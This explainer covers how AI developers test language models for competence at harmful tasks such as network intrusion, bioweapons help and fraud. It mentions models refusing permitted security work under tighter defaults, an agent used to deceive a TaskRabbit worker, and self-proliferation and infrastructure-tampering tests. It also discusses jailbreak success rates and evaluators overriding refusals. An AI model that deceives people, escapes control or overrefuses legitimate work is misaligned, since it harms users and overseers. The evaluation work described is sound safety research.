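# Testing language models for competence at harmful tasks

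## What does it mean to test a model for competence at harm?

Language models are computer programs that write text, and increasingly operate other software, in response to instructions. Most tests of them measure how often they correctly do something their makers or users want, such as translating a text or writing code. A smaller group of tests measures how well a model carries out harmful tasks, such as breaking into computer networks, assisting work on weapons, and persuading or defrauding people. Researchers call these tests dangerous capability evaluations, or simply capability evaluations. They measure what a model can do when it tries, with the best available help. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model and what protections it needs.

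In a simple case, an evaluator builds an imitation of a company's network, with a few servers, some staff accounts and one file that only the finance department may open. Security specialists call a simulated network like this a cyber range. The evaluator gives a language model a command line on one machine and tells it to fetch the file. If the model gets stuck on the second server, it fails the test, and its makers have less reason to worry. If it retrieves the file, it passes, which is worrying because a criminal with the same model could try the same thing on a real company.

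Google ran smaller exercises of this sort on its first Gemini models and described them in its technical report, *Gemini* (2023). The testers gave the models a command line and capture-the-flag challenges, which are security puzzles where the solver exploits a planted weakness to find a hidden piece of text. The stronger models solved various entry-level challenges, but all the models struggled with challenges that required longer exploration and planning.

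### Capability, propensity and safeguards

Whether the model on the imitation network endangers anyone depends on its capability, its propensity and the safeguards around it. Capability is what a model can do at its best, which here means how far into the network it gets when it makes a full attempt. Propensity is what a model tends to do in ordinary use. A safeguard is any measure that keeps people from using a harmful ability, such as training the model to refuse, filtering requests and answers, or giving access only to vetted customers.

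Each can change while the other two stay the same. Suppose the developer trains the model on more programming problems, and the new version reaches the finance file in six attempts out of ten, where the old one managed one. If its habits and the filters around it haven't changed, only its capability has risen. Now suppose an administrator asks each of two equally skilled versions to repair a broken backup on the network. One stops and asks for a password it lacks, while the other breaks into a neighbouring machine and takes the password from there. These versions differ in propensity. The developer could also leave the model alone and add a filter that blocks requests to attack networks. A member of the public would then get no help with an attack, but an employee with access to the model behind the filter would get as much as before.

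Refusal training blurs the boundary between safeguards and a model's tendencies, because it is meant as a safeguard but works by changing what the model tends to do. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) accordingly puts resistance to malicious users under alignment, its heading for whether a model is inclined to apply its abilities harmfully. A filter outside the model does not blur the boundary, because it leaves the model's tendencies unchanged.

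Measurements on commercial models suggest that the distinction holds in practice, at least in one field. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, tested twelve models from four families on chemical and biological topics. They scored how much hazardous knowledge each model disclosed in multiple-choice questions, how well it held up when an automated adversary pressed it over several turns, and how usable its answers were when it did comply. Across the models the three scores went together only weakly to moderately, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.56, and with twelve models even those figures are loose. Over 41 months of releases, knowledge rose within every family while resistance to pressure went different ways in different families. The researchers also separated requests that a provider's filter had silently dropped from requests that the model itself had refused, and found that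 silent drops reached a rate of 78.6% at the highest. Their automated judge gave scores some 18 to 24 points higher on a 100-point scale than three human experts did, so they use the scores to rank models and not to state how dangerous any one of them is. (They also use "dangerous capability" for the whole path from knowledge through bypassed refusals to usable output, which is wider than the sense here.)

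Evaluators measure capability separately because the other two may fail. Shevlane and colleagues propose, as a rule of thumb, treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it misbehaves on its own. A developer who knows the model's capability knows how much depends on the safeguards.

### Four kinds of test

The easiest test to run is a set of knowledge questions. Evaluators collect multiple-choice questions on a hazardous subject and count the right answers. The same questions work for every model, so results are easy to compare. But they measure only what a model discloses when asked directly, and a model that answers correctly about a technique may still be unable to carry it out. Jin and colleagues point out that testing knowledge alone also overstates risk, since a model may know hazardous facts and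 still refuse to share them.

In other tests the model does a whole task alone. The evaluator connects it to a scaffold, a program that lets it act, and the two together make an agent. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes how such an agent works. The scaffold sends the model a goal and a list of possible actions. The model writes out some reasoning and chooses an action, such as a command to run. The scaffold runs the command on a virtual machine, adds the result to the record of everything so far, and sends the record back to the model, which chooses again. The run ends when the model returns an answer or is clearly stuck. The imitation network requires this kind of test. Kinniment and colleagues argue that short, self-contained questions give limited information about dangerous abilities because the risk depends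 on what a system does in real surroundings.

Trials with human participants measure what people can do with a model's help or how a model can influence them. In an uplift trial, evaluators set two groups the same task, giving one group the model and the other only the tools they already had, such as a search engine. The uplift is the difference in their success. In a persuasion test, the model tries to influence the participants. Google, for example, had Gemini models try to persuade or deceive people in one-to-one conversations. Both kinds of trial come closer to the situations evaluators worry about than a set of written questions does, but they take time and money, and evaluators can seldom repeat them for every new version of a model.

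In expert probing, or red teaming, specialists in a subject such as chemistry or computer security work with the model and search for the most worrying results they can get, without a fixed list of questions. According to Shevlane and colleagues, OpenAI and its red teamers examined GPT-4's abilities in cybersecurity operations and its ability to purchase certain chemical compounds before its release in 2023. An expert may notice a danger that nobody had thought to write a question about. But two experts will rarely probe in the same way, so their findings are hard to compare between models, and a session that turns up nothing may only have been too short.

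### Threat models, proxy tasks and helpful-only models

A test result is hard to interpret without a threat model, a stated account of who would do what harm, by which steps, and where the language model would help. For the finance file, the threat model might be a small criminal group that wants to hold a company's records to ransom and has one employee's password, but has no one who can find a way from one machine to the next. The evaluator then knows to start the model inside the network with a password and score how far it moves. Jin and colleagues specify an adversary with general scientific literacy but no expertise in the field, who can query a commercial model repeatedly and has no laboratory. Readers can therefore infer little from their results about a state weapons programme. Shevlane and colleagues list unknown threat models as a limit of the whole method, since evaluators cannot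 anticipate every route to harm, especially those a very capable model might find.

Evaluators cannot let a model attack a real company to see whether it would succeed, so they use a proxy task, which is safe but needs the same skill as the harmful one. The imitation network is one proxy. Another is "Make-me-say", a game Google DeepMind developed to study manipulation, in which the model has to lead an unaware conversation partner to say a word the researchers picked in advance.

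How much we can conclude from a proxy task depends on how hard it is compared with the behaviour it stands in for. Kinniment and colleagues chose tasks that they judged easier than the behaviour they feared. If they were right, an agent that could not do the tasks could not carry out that behaviour either. Success would have been much weaker evidence, because an agent might manage the easier tasks and still fail at the harder behaviour.

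If the public version of a model refuses to touch the finance file, the evaluator learns that a safeguard worked but nothing about the model's skill. Some developers therefore keep a helpful-only version for testing, which does not refuse harmful requests. Kinniment and colleagues used versions of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude that did refuse, so human overseers overrode the refusals and let the runs continue, because the researchers wanted to test the agents' ability rather than their inclination. In one run on a phishing task (tricking someone into giving up a password by email), the agent refused ten times, in about 6% of its actions. The researchers expected such overrides to reveal only a little about what a malicious person could do after retraining the model.

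### From GPT-2 to the first test suites, 2019–2024

Newer systems have long surpassed every model in this history, so the scores are only of historical interest, but evaluators still use many of the methods.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue any text a user typed in, and held back the full version. The announcement, *Better Language Models*, listed possible misuses, including misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive social media posts, spam and phishing. OpenAI then published the model in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, and used the intervals to study risks and benefits. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company's report on this staged release, sorted possible abusers into three tiers, an early form of threat model, and reported minimal evidence of misuse. The staged release showed that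 a developer could look for harm before releasing the full model.

For *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (2021), researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tested how well GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, could do the work of a disinformation campaign. They divided the work into six tasks, and often had a person write the prompts and edit the output. GPT-3 excelled at producing many short messages on a set theme, such as climate change denial, with little human involvement. It also did well at longer stories that fitted a given worldview. It rewrote news articles to a chosen slant reasonably well, though on a small sample, and it easily copied the style of the QAnon conspiracy theory. With a human partner, it took minutes to produce credible messages aimed at particular social groups.

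The researchers tested the remaining task, persuasion, with a survey. Respondents read short messages, written by GPT-3 and selected by people, about withdrawing troops from Afghanistan or imposing sanctions on China. The share of respondents who opposed the sanctions doubled after they read five messages. According to Dunhill (2021), in *AI Writes False News Remarkably Well With Little Human Input*, the messages were at least somewhat convincing 63% of the time. Press accounts differ on the number of respondents. Dunhill gives 1,171, while Infosecurity Magazine (2021), covering a conference talk by the researchers, gives around 1,700.

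The significance of the doubling was open to dispute from the start. The Next Web (2021) objected that GPT-3 could not dupe people on its own, and the survey did measure the combined work of GPT-3 and the people who picked its messages. A survey answer is also weak evidence of a lasting change of mind. CSET, however, called its results a low-end estimate, because an adversary with more resources and fewer scruples could get more out of the model. A later experiment, *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024), found that readers of GPT-3's propaganda were nearly as persuaded as readers of real propaganda from Iran or Russia.

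The CSET study also showed that a model's faults may matter less in harmful work than in honest work. GPT-3 lost track of the narrative and tended towards extreme views, which are serious defects in a news report, but the researchers judged them less significant in disinformation. They stressed obstacles outside the text instead. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Andrew Lohn of CSET said that a campaign would need a great many social media accounts, and that the cost was prohibitive for individual hackers but not for powerful states.

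Outside testing for dangerous abilities became part of preparing a major release with GPT-4 in March 2023. Before the wider release of GPT-4 and Claude, ARC Evals, a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center that later became the independent organisation METR, tested both models for self-proliferation, the ability to acquire resources and run copies of themselves beyond human control. During this work, the testers used GPT-4 to generate deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. For disinformation, OpenAI relied partly on inference from GPT-4's general abilities. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it expected the model to be better than GPT-3 at producing realistic, targeted content. This prediction was plausible but did not measure the harmful skill.

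Two months later Shevlane and colleagues, a group from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes, set out the general case for such tests. They argued that developers train models for broad usefulness and the models pick up abilities that nobody sought or foresaw, so someone has to test for the harmful ones. They named nine, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition and long-horizon planning. They were concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. They left aside the risk that a model does an important task badly, because existing accuracy tests already covered it. They acknowledged that published results and question sets could help a malicious actor, and that an evaluation could miss abilities a model already had. For example, GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting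 it to reason step by step significantly improved its performance.

Kinniment and colleagues at ARC Evals created one of the first suites of realistic tasks to test how close agents were to "autonomous replication and adaptation", which means earning money, buying computing power with it, installing themselves on new machines and changing strategy when one fails. Four agents each attempted twelve tasks, from finding a password in a file system to carrying out a complete phishing attack on a student who had agreed to take part. Nine of the 48 attempts succeeded, and no agent completed any of the eight hardest tasks. In the phishing test, one agent took more than a hundred actions, researched a different person with the same name, made an unconvincing copy of a login page and got stuck while signing up for web hosting.

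The researchers concluded that these agents were far from replicating on their own, but warned that the result set no upper limit on what the same models could do with better scaffolds or further training. They had a hint of this in their own data, where the release version of GPT-4 completed a few more tasks than the pre-release version. OpenAI had trained the release version further to be both more helpful and more harmless. The earlier version could also take in less text at a time, so the comparison is not clean, but it gave no sign that training for harmlessness had reduced the underlying skill.

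Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind extended the approach in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). Jin and colleagues describe the work as putting the proposals of Shevlane and colleagues into practice, with one suite of tests covering cyber skills, self-proliferation and self-reasoning. Google had already reported similar tests in *Gemini*, where agents built on its models were not close to succeeding at most of the self-proliferation tasks. The testers also gave the models an incentive to tamper with the infrastructure around them, but without hints the models generally failed to identify the opportunity.

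## How do these measurements differ from error rates?

The test suites of 2023 and 2024 took their scoring method from ordinary accuracy tests. An evaluator runs a model on a set of tasks and counts how many it completes. Accuracy tests are mainly used to find the error rate, the share of cases in which the model fails to do what its makers or users want. If a model gets 8 of 100 translations wrong, its error rate is 8%, and everybody would prefer a lower one. But most people would prefer the model to fail when the task is a break-in.

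The same improvement can lower a model's error rate and make it more dangerous. Suppose a job has ten steps and the model has to get every one right. With an error rate of 10% per step, it finishes the job 0.9^10 of the time, or about 35%. If its makers cut the error rate to 1% per step, it finishes about 90% of the time. The calculation is the same whether the ten steps install a software update or take over a server. In its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), which documents the tests on a model for biologists, OpenAI says that errors in laboratory work also compound across steps, so one step with a low success rate can hold back a whole project.

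### Four quantities

Evaluators who write about harmful use report three quantities besides the error rate, and readers easily confuse them because all can appear as percentages.

| Quantity | What evaluators count | Over which cases | A high value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Failures at what makers or users want | Ordinary, wanted tasks | Bad for users |
| Compliance rate | Requests the model attempts instead of refusing | Harmful requests | Bad, since refusals are not stopping misuse |
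| Success rate | Attempts that reach the harmful goal | Harmful tasks the model has attempted | Bad, since the model could do the harm |
| Uplift | Extra success that people gain from the model | People set the same harmful task with and without it | Bad, since the model adds to what people could already do |

A compliance rate depends heavily on which requests the evaluator chose. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI tested its flagship model, Astra, on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. OpenAI had generated these prompts by attacking its earlier models, so those models refused less often than Astra did. The company warns that the earlier models' scores do not represent real traffic. Requests collected from ordinary users would produce quite different rates for the same models.

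A model's compliance can also change after release. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tests models with BioTIER, a set of 542 biology prompts that range from harmless topics to ones it thinks developers should restrict. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. Its *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes one such change. After Google added refusals to the Gemini 3.1 Pro API, the model's refusals of hazardous prompts rose by almost 30%, and its answers to permitted prompts did not suffer. SecureBio scores the two groups separately because a model should refuse hazardous prompts but answer permitted ones.

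A success rate, by contrast, should not change when only the safeguards do. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several variants of a later OpenAI model, all built on the same checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's parameters) but with different safeguards. With the outer filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests about evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every one. Compliance on that test fell from nearly complete to zero within weeks, but the drop gives no reason to think the underlying model had become less capable in biology.

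Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose to express uplift as a ratio instead of a difference:

U = (success with the model) / (success without it)

If 4% of the unaided group complete the task and 20% of the assisted group do, U is 5. If nobody completes it unaided and some do with the model, U is infinite, and the researchers treat this as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny.

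The uplift ratio U lets evaluators compare tasks scored in different units, but its maximum depends on how often people succeed without the model. A group that already succeeds 50% of the time can improve to 100% at most, which is a gain of 50 percentage points but a U of only 2. An improvement from 4% to 20% is a smaller gain, 16 points, but gives a U of 5. Reports of uplift are therefore easiest to interpret when they give both success rates.

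A model with a high success rate gives little uplift if the people using it could have done the task anyway. A model that always fails on its own can still help a person past the one step where they were stuck. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore recommend a third condition, in which the model does the task alone, to show whether the person contributed anything beyond passing on its output.

### Multiplying the chances

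Compliance and success combine in a simple formula:

P(harm done) = P(attempts) × P(succeeds, given an attempt)

"Harm done" here means that the model completes the harmful task it was given. Suppose model A attempts 40% of harmful requests and succeeds at 10% of those, so it completes 0.40 × 0.10 = 4% of all the requests. Model B attempts only 4% but succeeds at 90% of those, so it completes 0.04 × 0.90 = 3.6%, which makes it slightly safer on this measure.

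Suppose someone finds a reliable way around the refusals, or steals the model and retrains it, so that it attempts every request. If the success rates hold for the requests it used to refuse, A completes 10% of them and B completes 90%. The products, 4% and 3.6%, were close only because B refused nearly every request. A developer who knows only those two figures cannot tell which model needs stronger protection.

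OpenAI's releases of autumn 2026 show that a model can become better at attacks while becoming less willing to help with them and failing more often at legitimate work. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target program in 53.5% of attempts on a test using recently disclosed browser flaws, against 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI tightened the default restrictions on riskier requests at the same time. It acknowledged that the new model was less useful than its predecessor for permitted security work, so a security researcher with a legitimate job would have seen it fail more often.

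The formula is exact only if both factors come from the same requests under the same conditions, and published figures often don't meet that requirement. In its August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI explains that it runs safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning setting available to users, which covers the vast majority of use, and capability tests at the highest, to find an upper bound. The reasoning setting controls how much a model works through a problem before answering. Each choice makes sense for its purpose, but multiplying a compliance rate from the low setting by a success rate from the high one gives a number that doesn't describe the model at any setting people use.

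Averages can also mislead when a test mixes different kinds of request. Suppose half the requests ask for simple scams and half for network attacks. A model attempts 80% of the scams and none of the attacks, so its average compliance rate is 40%. With its refusals removed, it would succeed at 10% of the scams and 90% of the attacks, an average of 50%. The model completes 4% of the requests (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1), not the 20% that comes from multiplying the two averages. If it instead attempted 80% of the attacks and none of the scams, the averages would be the same but it would complete 36%.

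Even a correct average gives every request the same weight, however harmful it is. If a test set has 99 requests for rude emails and one for help with a weapon, a model that refuses all the emails but helps with the weapon has a compliance rate of only 1%. Evaluators can avoid hiding serious failures this way by reporting each kind of harm separately.

### When the attacker can try again

An office worker who asks a model for a spreadsheet formula wants the first answer to be right, and will stop using the model if it succeeds 5% of the time. An attacker may be willing to try fifty times with a model that has the same success rate.

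Researchers who test models on programming call the chance of at least one success in k attempts pass@k. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and in every other case at least one succeeds:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 5% and an attacker makes k = 50 attempts, the chance that all of them fail is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so the attacker has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. A 95% error rate may therefore offer very little protection against an attacker with patience and a computing budget, even though it makes the model sound incompetent.

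The formula assumes that attempts are independent, with the same chance of success each time. This assumption fails if the 5% is an average over tasks of different difficulty. If a model can always break into five of a hundred networks and never into the other ninety-five, its average success rate is 5%, but fifty attempts on each network will still get it into only five. Repeated attempts help only when the model fails by chance, such as through an unlucky early choice, rather than because it lacks the skill.

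The formula can also underestimate the chance of success when an attacker learns from each failure. But some failures make further attempts harder. A failed intrusion may alert the defenders, who then change the passwords, and a provider may close an account after a few suspicious requests. The attacker also has to recognise a success. That is easy if the model returns a stolen file, and much harder if it returns fifty different laboratory plans that would each take weeks to test.

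Evaluators make assumptions about repeated attempts when they score a model, and they don't always point them out. In a test called ExploitBench, OpenAI gave Astra five attempts at each software flaw and awarded full marks if any attempt took complete control of the program. In its tests against persistent jailbreakers, the model passed only if it avoided unsafe help in all n attacks. A third rule scores the most common answer across many attempts. Suppose a model picks the right option 30% of the time and one particular wrong option 70% of the time. Its average score on the question is 30%. It almost always gets zero if only its most common answer counts, but it passes 83% of the time if one success in five attempts is enough.

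The most-common-answer rule suits a threat model in which the user cannot tell good answers from bad ones and must go with the majority. Best-of-five suits one in which the attacker can check the results. Both rules are valid, but a score is hard to interpret without knowing which one the evaluator used.

### What a few runs can rule out

Long tests are expensive, so evaluators often run them only a few times. If a model fails all ten runs of an attack, its success rate is probably low, but it may not be zero. A model with a 10% chance of success on each run would fail all ten about 35% of the time.

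If a model's true success rate is p, the chance that it fails ten times in a row is (1 − p)^10. The highest success rate reasonably consistent with ten failures can be defined as the p that makes this chance 5%, which is called the one-sided 95% upper bound. Setting (1 − p)^10 = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%, so a model that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate of about one in four.

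The bound shrinks slowly as runs are added. When every run fails, it is roughly three divided by the number of runs, so it takes fifty runs to bring it down to about 6% and three hundred to reach about 1%. A test with few runs can therefore miss a model with a high pass@k. A model with a true success rate of 5% would fail all ten runs about 60% of the time, but an attacker with fifty independent attempts would still have the 92% chance of at least one success worked out above.

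Infobae reports that in the security firm Irregular's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, no model managed to attack a fully protected target, and the fifteen hardest challenges went unsolved. If those fifteen were a random sample of such targets, the upper bound on the share the model could break would be about 18%. Nobody draws challenges at random, and if the testers picked especially hard ones, the failures are stronger evidence that the share is low. They still don't show that it is zero.

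Small samples distort uplift too. Suppose 10% of people could complete a task without a model, and an evaluator recruits ten people for the unaided group. There is a 35% chance that none of them succeeds. If anyone in the group using the model then succeeded, the ratio U would be infinite, and the trial would seem to show that the model provided a new capability, even though some people already had it.

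A study can raise a false alarm by finding an ability the model lacks, or it can miss an ability the model has. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that a miss is worse, because it may leave on the market a model that helps a malicious user cross a catastrophic threshold. Behavioural scientists usually guard most against false alarms, but the researchers want uplift studies to guard most against misses. They recommend enough participants to give a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would cause concern, such as U = 5. If a study finds no significant difference, they want nobody to call the model safe until the study also shows that any remaining effect lies within limits set in advance.

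How cautious a developer should be depends on how much harm a miss and a false alarm would each do. Let p be the probability that the model has the dangerous ability. Restricting the model is worthwhile if p × (harm from a miss) is greater than (1 − p) × (harm from a false alarm). If a miss does twenty times as much harm as a false alarm, restriction is worthwhile when p is above 1/21, or just under 5%. On that assumption, a developer should act on evidence far too weak to support the claim that the model is dangerous.

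Vaccaro and colleagues also favour lenient corrections when a study tests many hypotheses at once, since strict ones can hide real risks. But lenient corrections allow more false alarms. Without any correction, twenty independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have about a 64% chance of producing at least one. The researchers suggest publishing corrected and uncorrected results side by side, but someone still has to decide what to do about a warning that appears in only one of them. If a false alarm leads to restrictions, they fall on people such as the vulnerability researchers whose legitimate work OpenAI's tighter defaults already limit.

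### How evaluators score a refusal

A refusal doesn't show how skilled a model is, so evaluators need a rule for scoring it. If they count it as a failure, they treat refusing as being unable to answer. If they leave the question out, they assume that the model would have done as well on it as on the others. If they count the refusal as a success, they assume that the model could have answered correctly.

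OpenAI does the last of these for its tests of whether a model could help a novice make a known biological weapon, and calls the result a conservative upper bound. It set an indicative threshold for each of the four tests based on how experts did on them, and treats a score above the threshold as a sign of what it calls "High" capability. GPT-6 Astra scored as follows.

| Test | Refusals counted as failures | Refusals counted as successes | Indicative threshold |
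|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.78% | 63.11% | 31% |
| Correcting published laboratory protocols | 41.36% | 45.37% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63.33% | 90.00% | 80% |
| Correcting unpublished laboratory protocols | 48.44% | 63.46% | 36.4% |

The scoring rule changed the verdict only on the tacit knowledge test. This test, which OpenAI built with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, has sixty multiple-choice questions on things people usually learn only by working in the field. Astra's two scores correspond to 38 and 54 correct answers, so the way refusals are scored makes a difference of sixteen questions.

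We can check the assumption with a later model. In October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development, to approved organisations only, and published its test results in the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026). According to the news site Infobae, the model has the same parameters as GPT-6 Astra, without additional training, and differs only in the limits on what it answers and who may use it. It refused 9.4% of the tacit knowledge questions, while Astra had refused 29.2%.

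GPT-Rosalind-6 was graded on the most common of its 32 answers to each question. It scored 78.3% (47 of 60) with refusals counted as failures and 85.0% (51 of 60) with refusals counted as successes. The indicative threshold is 80%, or 48 questions, so whether the model reaches it on this test depends on how refusals are scored.

Astra and the other model share their parameters, so they presumably know the same biology. Counting refusals as failures still puts Astra fifteen points behind, which shows how badly that rule can understate ability. Counting refusals as successes puts Astra ahead, 90.0% to 85.0%, but only because it refused more, and it would probably have got some of those questions wrong. The best estimate for the shared parameters is therefore between 78.3% and 85.0%, with some uncertainty from chance because the test had only sixty questions.

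SecureBio uses the remaining rule in its own tests of Astra, which is to report the percentage of correct answers among the questions the model did not refuse. If the sixteen disputed questions on the Gryphon Scientific test are the ones Astra refused, this method would give it 38 out of 44, or 86%. The same calculation for GPT-Rosalind-6 gives 47 out of 56, or 84%. These figures are close, as they should be for models with identical parameters. But the method would overstate the competence of a model that refused mainly the hardest questions, because its score would be based on the easier ones.

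Because refusals count as successes, a model that refused everything would score 100%. If a developer trains a new version to refuse more, its adjusted score rises even if it has learned nothing. OpenAI noticed this with Astra and attributed the very large jumps in some of its scores mostly to safety training. Counting refusals this way is defensible as a precaution, since it errs towards keeping safeguards in place, but it makes the scores a poor measure of progress.

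Testing a helpful-only version of the model avoids most of the problem, and OpenAI did this in its tests for the higher, "Critical" level of biological capability. Even then, better tools or further training could bring out more capability, so OpenAI calls its evaluations a lower bound on potential capability. An adjusted score is therefore a lower bound except in its treatment of refusals, where it is an upper bound.

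### Indices of refusal

Public rankings of "safe" models mostly measure compliance. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched one, the Safety Index, in December 2026 and describes it in *Toward a safer future* (2026). The index combines five evaluations of how reliably models refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones. A model that refused everything would top a ranking based on refusals alone, so the company averages the refusal rate on harmful requests with the compliance rate on harmless ones and gives refusals more weight. It tests commercial models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models (those with published parameters) locally, without outside filters.

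The first version covers harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. Artificial Analysis left out areas where the right answer is a matter of judgement, such as manipulation and bias, and areas that depend heavily on context, such as data privacy. It plans to add them later.

The index also doesn't measure what happens after a model agrees to help. Of the two invented models above, its refusal component would rank B, which attempts 4% of harmful requests, far ahead of A, which attempts 40%, even though B succeeds nine times as often when it attempts one. Artificial Analysis also plots the index against its measure of general intelligence, which gives a rough idea of how much capability a safeguard is holding back, but general intelligence is an imprecise proxy for skill at a particular harmful task.

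In 2024, *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, by Alexandra Souly and colleagues, drew attention to the difference between agreeing to a harmful request and helping with it. Many earlier studies had counted a jailbreak as successful whenever the model did not refuse. Souly and colleagues also graded how useful the answers were, and found that many were too vague or inaccurate to help anyone. Some jailbreaks that were good at getting past refusals also made the model worse at the task. Success rates based on refusals alone had therefore exaggerated how dangerous those jailbreaks were. The models they tested are long out of date, and newer ones may lose less of their skill when jailbroken, but a compliance rate still doesn't measure whether the answers are useful.

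Some evaluators now grade the content of the answers. In its tests with persistent attackers, OpenAI scored Astra's responses by whether they could meaningfully help with the harmful request. This is closer to a success rate, but a judge's opinion that an answer would help is weaker evidence than a person's actual success using it. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly criticize red teaming because it typically ends as soon as harmful content appears, before anyone checks what a user could do with it or could have found through a web search.

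The security company Gray Swan measures how well models resist deliberate attack. The chemical and biological misuse benchmarks on its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of test results, measure the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 5.7% and 6.2%. The benchmarks don't measure how much a competent attacker would gain after breaking the safeguards.

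They are also figures for one attempt. If attempts were independent, a 2.9% chance would grow to about 77% over fifty. Results from Gray Swan's own competition give reason to doubt that they are. In its Hazard Hunt of November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, an average of more than 1,200 per person, and broke the safeguards 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. If those attempts had been independent, about 160 messages would have given a participant a 99% chance of at least one break, but only 1,179 participants (26%) ever managed one.

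Some of the others may have given up after a few messages. But those who broke a model did so an average of 133 times each, which suggests that people who found a working method kept using it. The 2.8% is an average over many people who never succeeded and a minority who succeeded repeatedly, and a developer deciding how much to trust its safeguards has to plan for that minority.

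## How is a test of harmful competence built?

Evaluators build a test of harmful competence by starting from a particular harm and working back to tasks they can run safely. They name the outcome and the person who wants it, break the path into steps, identify the steps that currently stop that person, and choose a safe task to stand in for each. Then they measure how well people do these tasks without the model, write a grading rule, and decide what result would cause alarm.

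An evaluator might want to know, for example, whether a new model would make invoice fraud easier. In this fraud, a criminal poses as a supplier and persuades a firm to pay a bill into the wrong account.

### From a feared harm to a safe task

"Invoice fraud" is too broad to test. The evaluator narrows the outcome to a small firm paying at least $5,000 into an account the criminal controls. The actor is one person who has $500, ordinary computer skills and no accomplices, and who writes the firm's language badly. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines from the US standards agency, calls a threat model like this a "threat profile". One ability may need several profiles, since a criminal gang and a state would use it differently.

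Studies of weapons specify the actor more closely. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an unreleased model helped non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The biological part accepted people who had completed at least one college-level course in a subject such as microbiology but had not finished a major or minor in the life sciences. Participants received a page on the imagined attacker's life and motives, a budget of $7,500 and a goal of at least 100 casualties. The results therefore apply to beginners with little money.

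The path to the false payment has three main steps. The criminal finds a firm and the person who pays its bills, wins that person's approval for the payment, and moves the money before a bank freezes it. The evaluator estimates from case records and expert opinion how often the actor now gets through each step. Suppose the estimates are 90%, 5% and 50%. The chance of completing the fraud is then:

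0.90 × 0.05 × 0.50 = 2.25%

A model that made the criminal's research perfect would raise the overall chance of success only from 2.25% to 2.5%. Raising the approval rate from 5% to 15% would triple that chance to 6.75%, so the evaluator should test whether the model can help the criminal win approval.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains the same idea with a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which the harm becomes feasible for a given actor, and the ladder is what the actor already has, such as money, expertise and equipment. A model matters when it adds a missing rung. An experienced swindler who can already persuade a bookkeeper would gain much less from this model than the actor in the example.

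An evaluator cannot defraud a real firm, so she invents one with suppliers, records, mailboxes and an imitation bank. She recruits volunteers to play the bookkeepers without knowing which of their messages are fraudulent. Other volunteers play the criminal and try to get a payment approved.

This proxy covers only one part of the fraud, so success on it doesn't show that the criminal could get the money out. A test of polite business emails would be easier to run but less like the fraud, and NIST accepts distant proxies only where a large error is tolerable. The closest test is to carry out the misuse itself with the target's permission, such as an authorised attack on a company's computers.

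### Marginal risk

Suppose the volunteers who use the model win approval in 18 of 100 attempts. Some of them might have succeeded without it, so the evaluator also tests a second group that has the internet but no model. If that group succeeds in 6 of 100 attempts, the model has added 12 percentage points to the success rate.

NIST's guidelines apply to marginal risk, the additional or novel risk that a model introduces. CSIS also wants evaluators to measure what a model adds to the tools an actor already has. A test of marginal risk has to compare people who have the model with similar people who don't, rather than compare the model's answers with an answer key as an accuracy test does. It therefore needs a control group or some other record of what people can do without the model.

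Success rates may not capture everything a model adds. CSIS also lists changes in speed, scale, reliability, concealment and required expertise. For example, the model might leave the approval rate unchanged but let one criminal write to two hundred firms at once. A trial that gives each volunteer a single target would not measure this. CSIS also recommends that evaluators record what people still have to do themselves and whether the same capability helps defenders. For example, a bookkeeper could use a model to check suspicious invoices.

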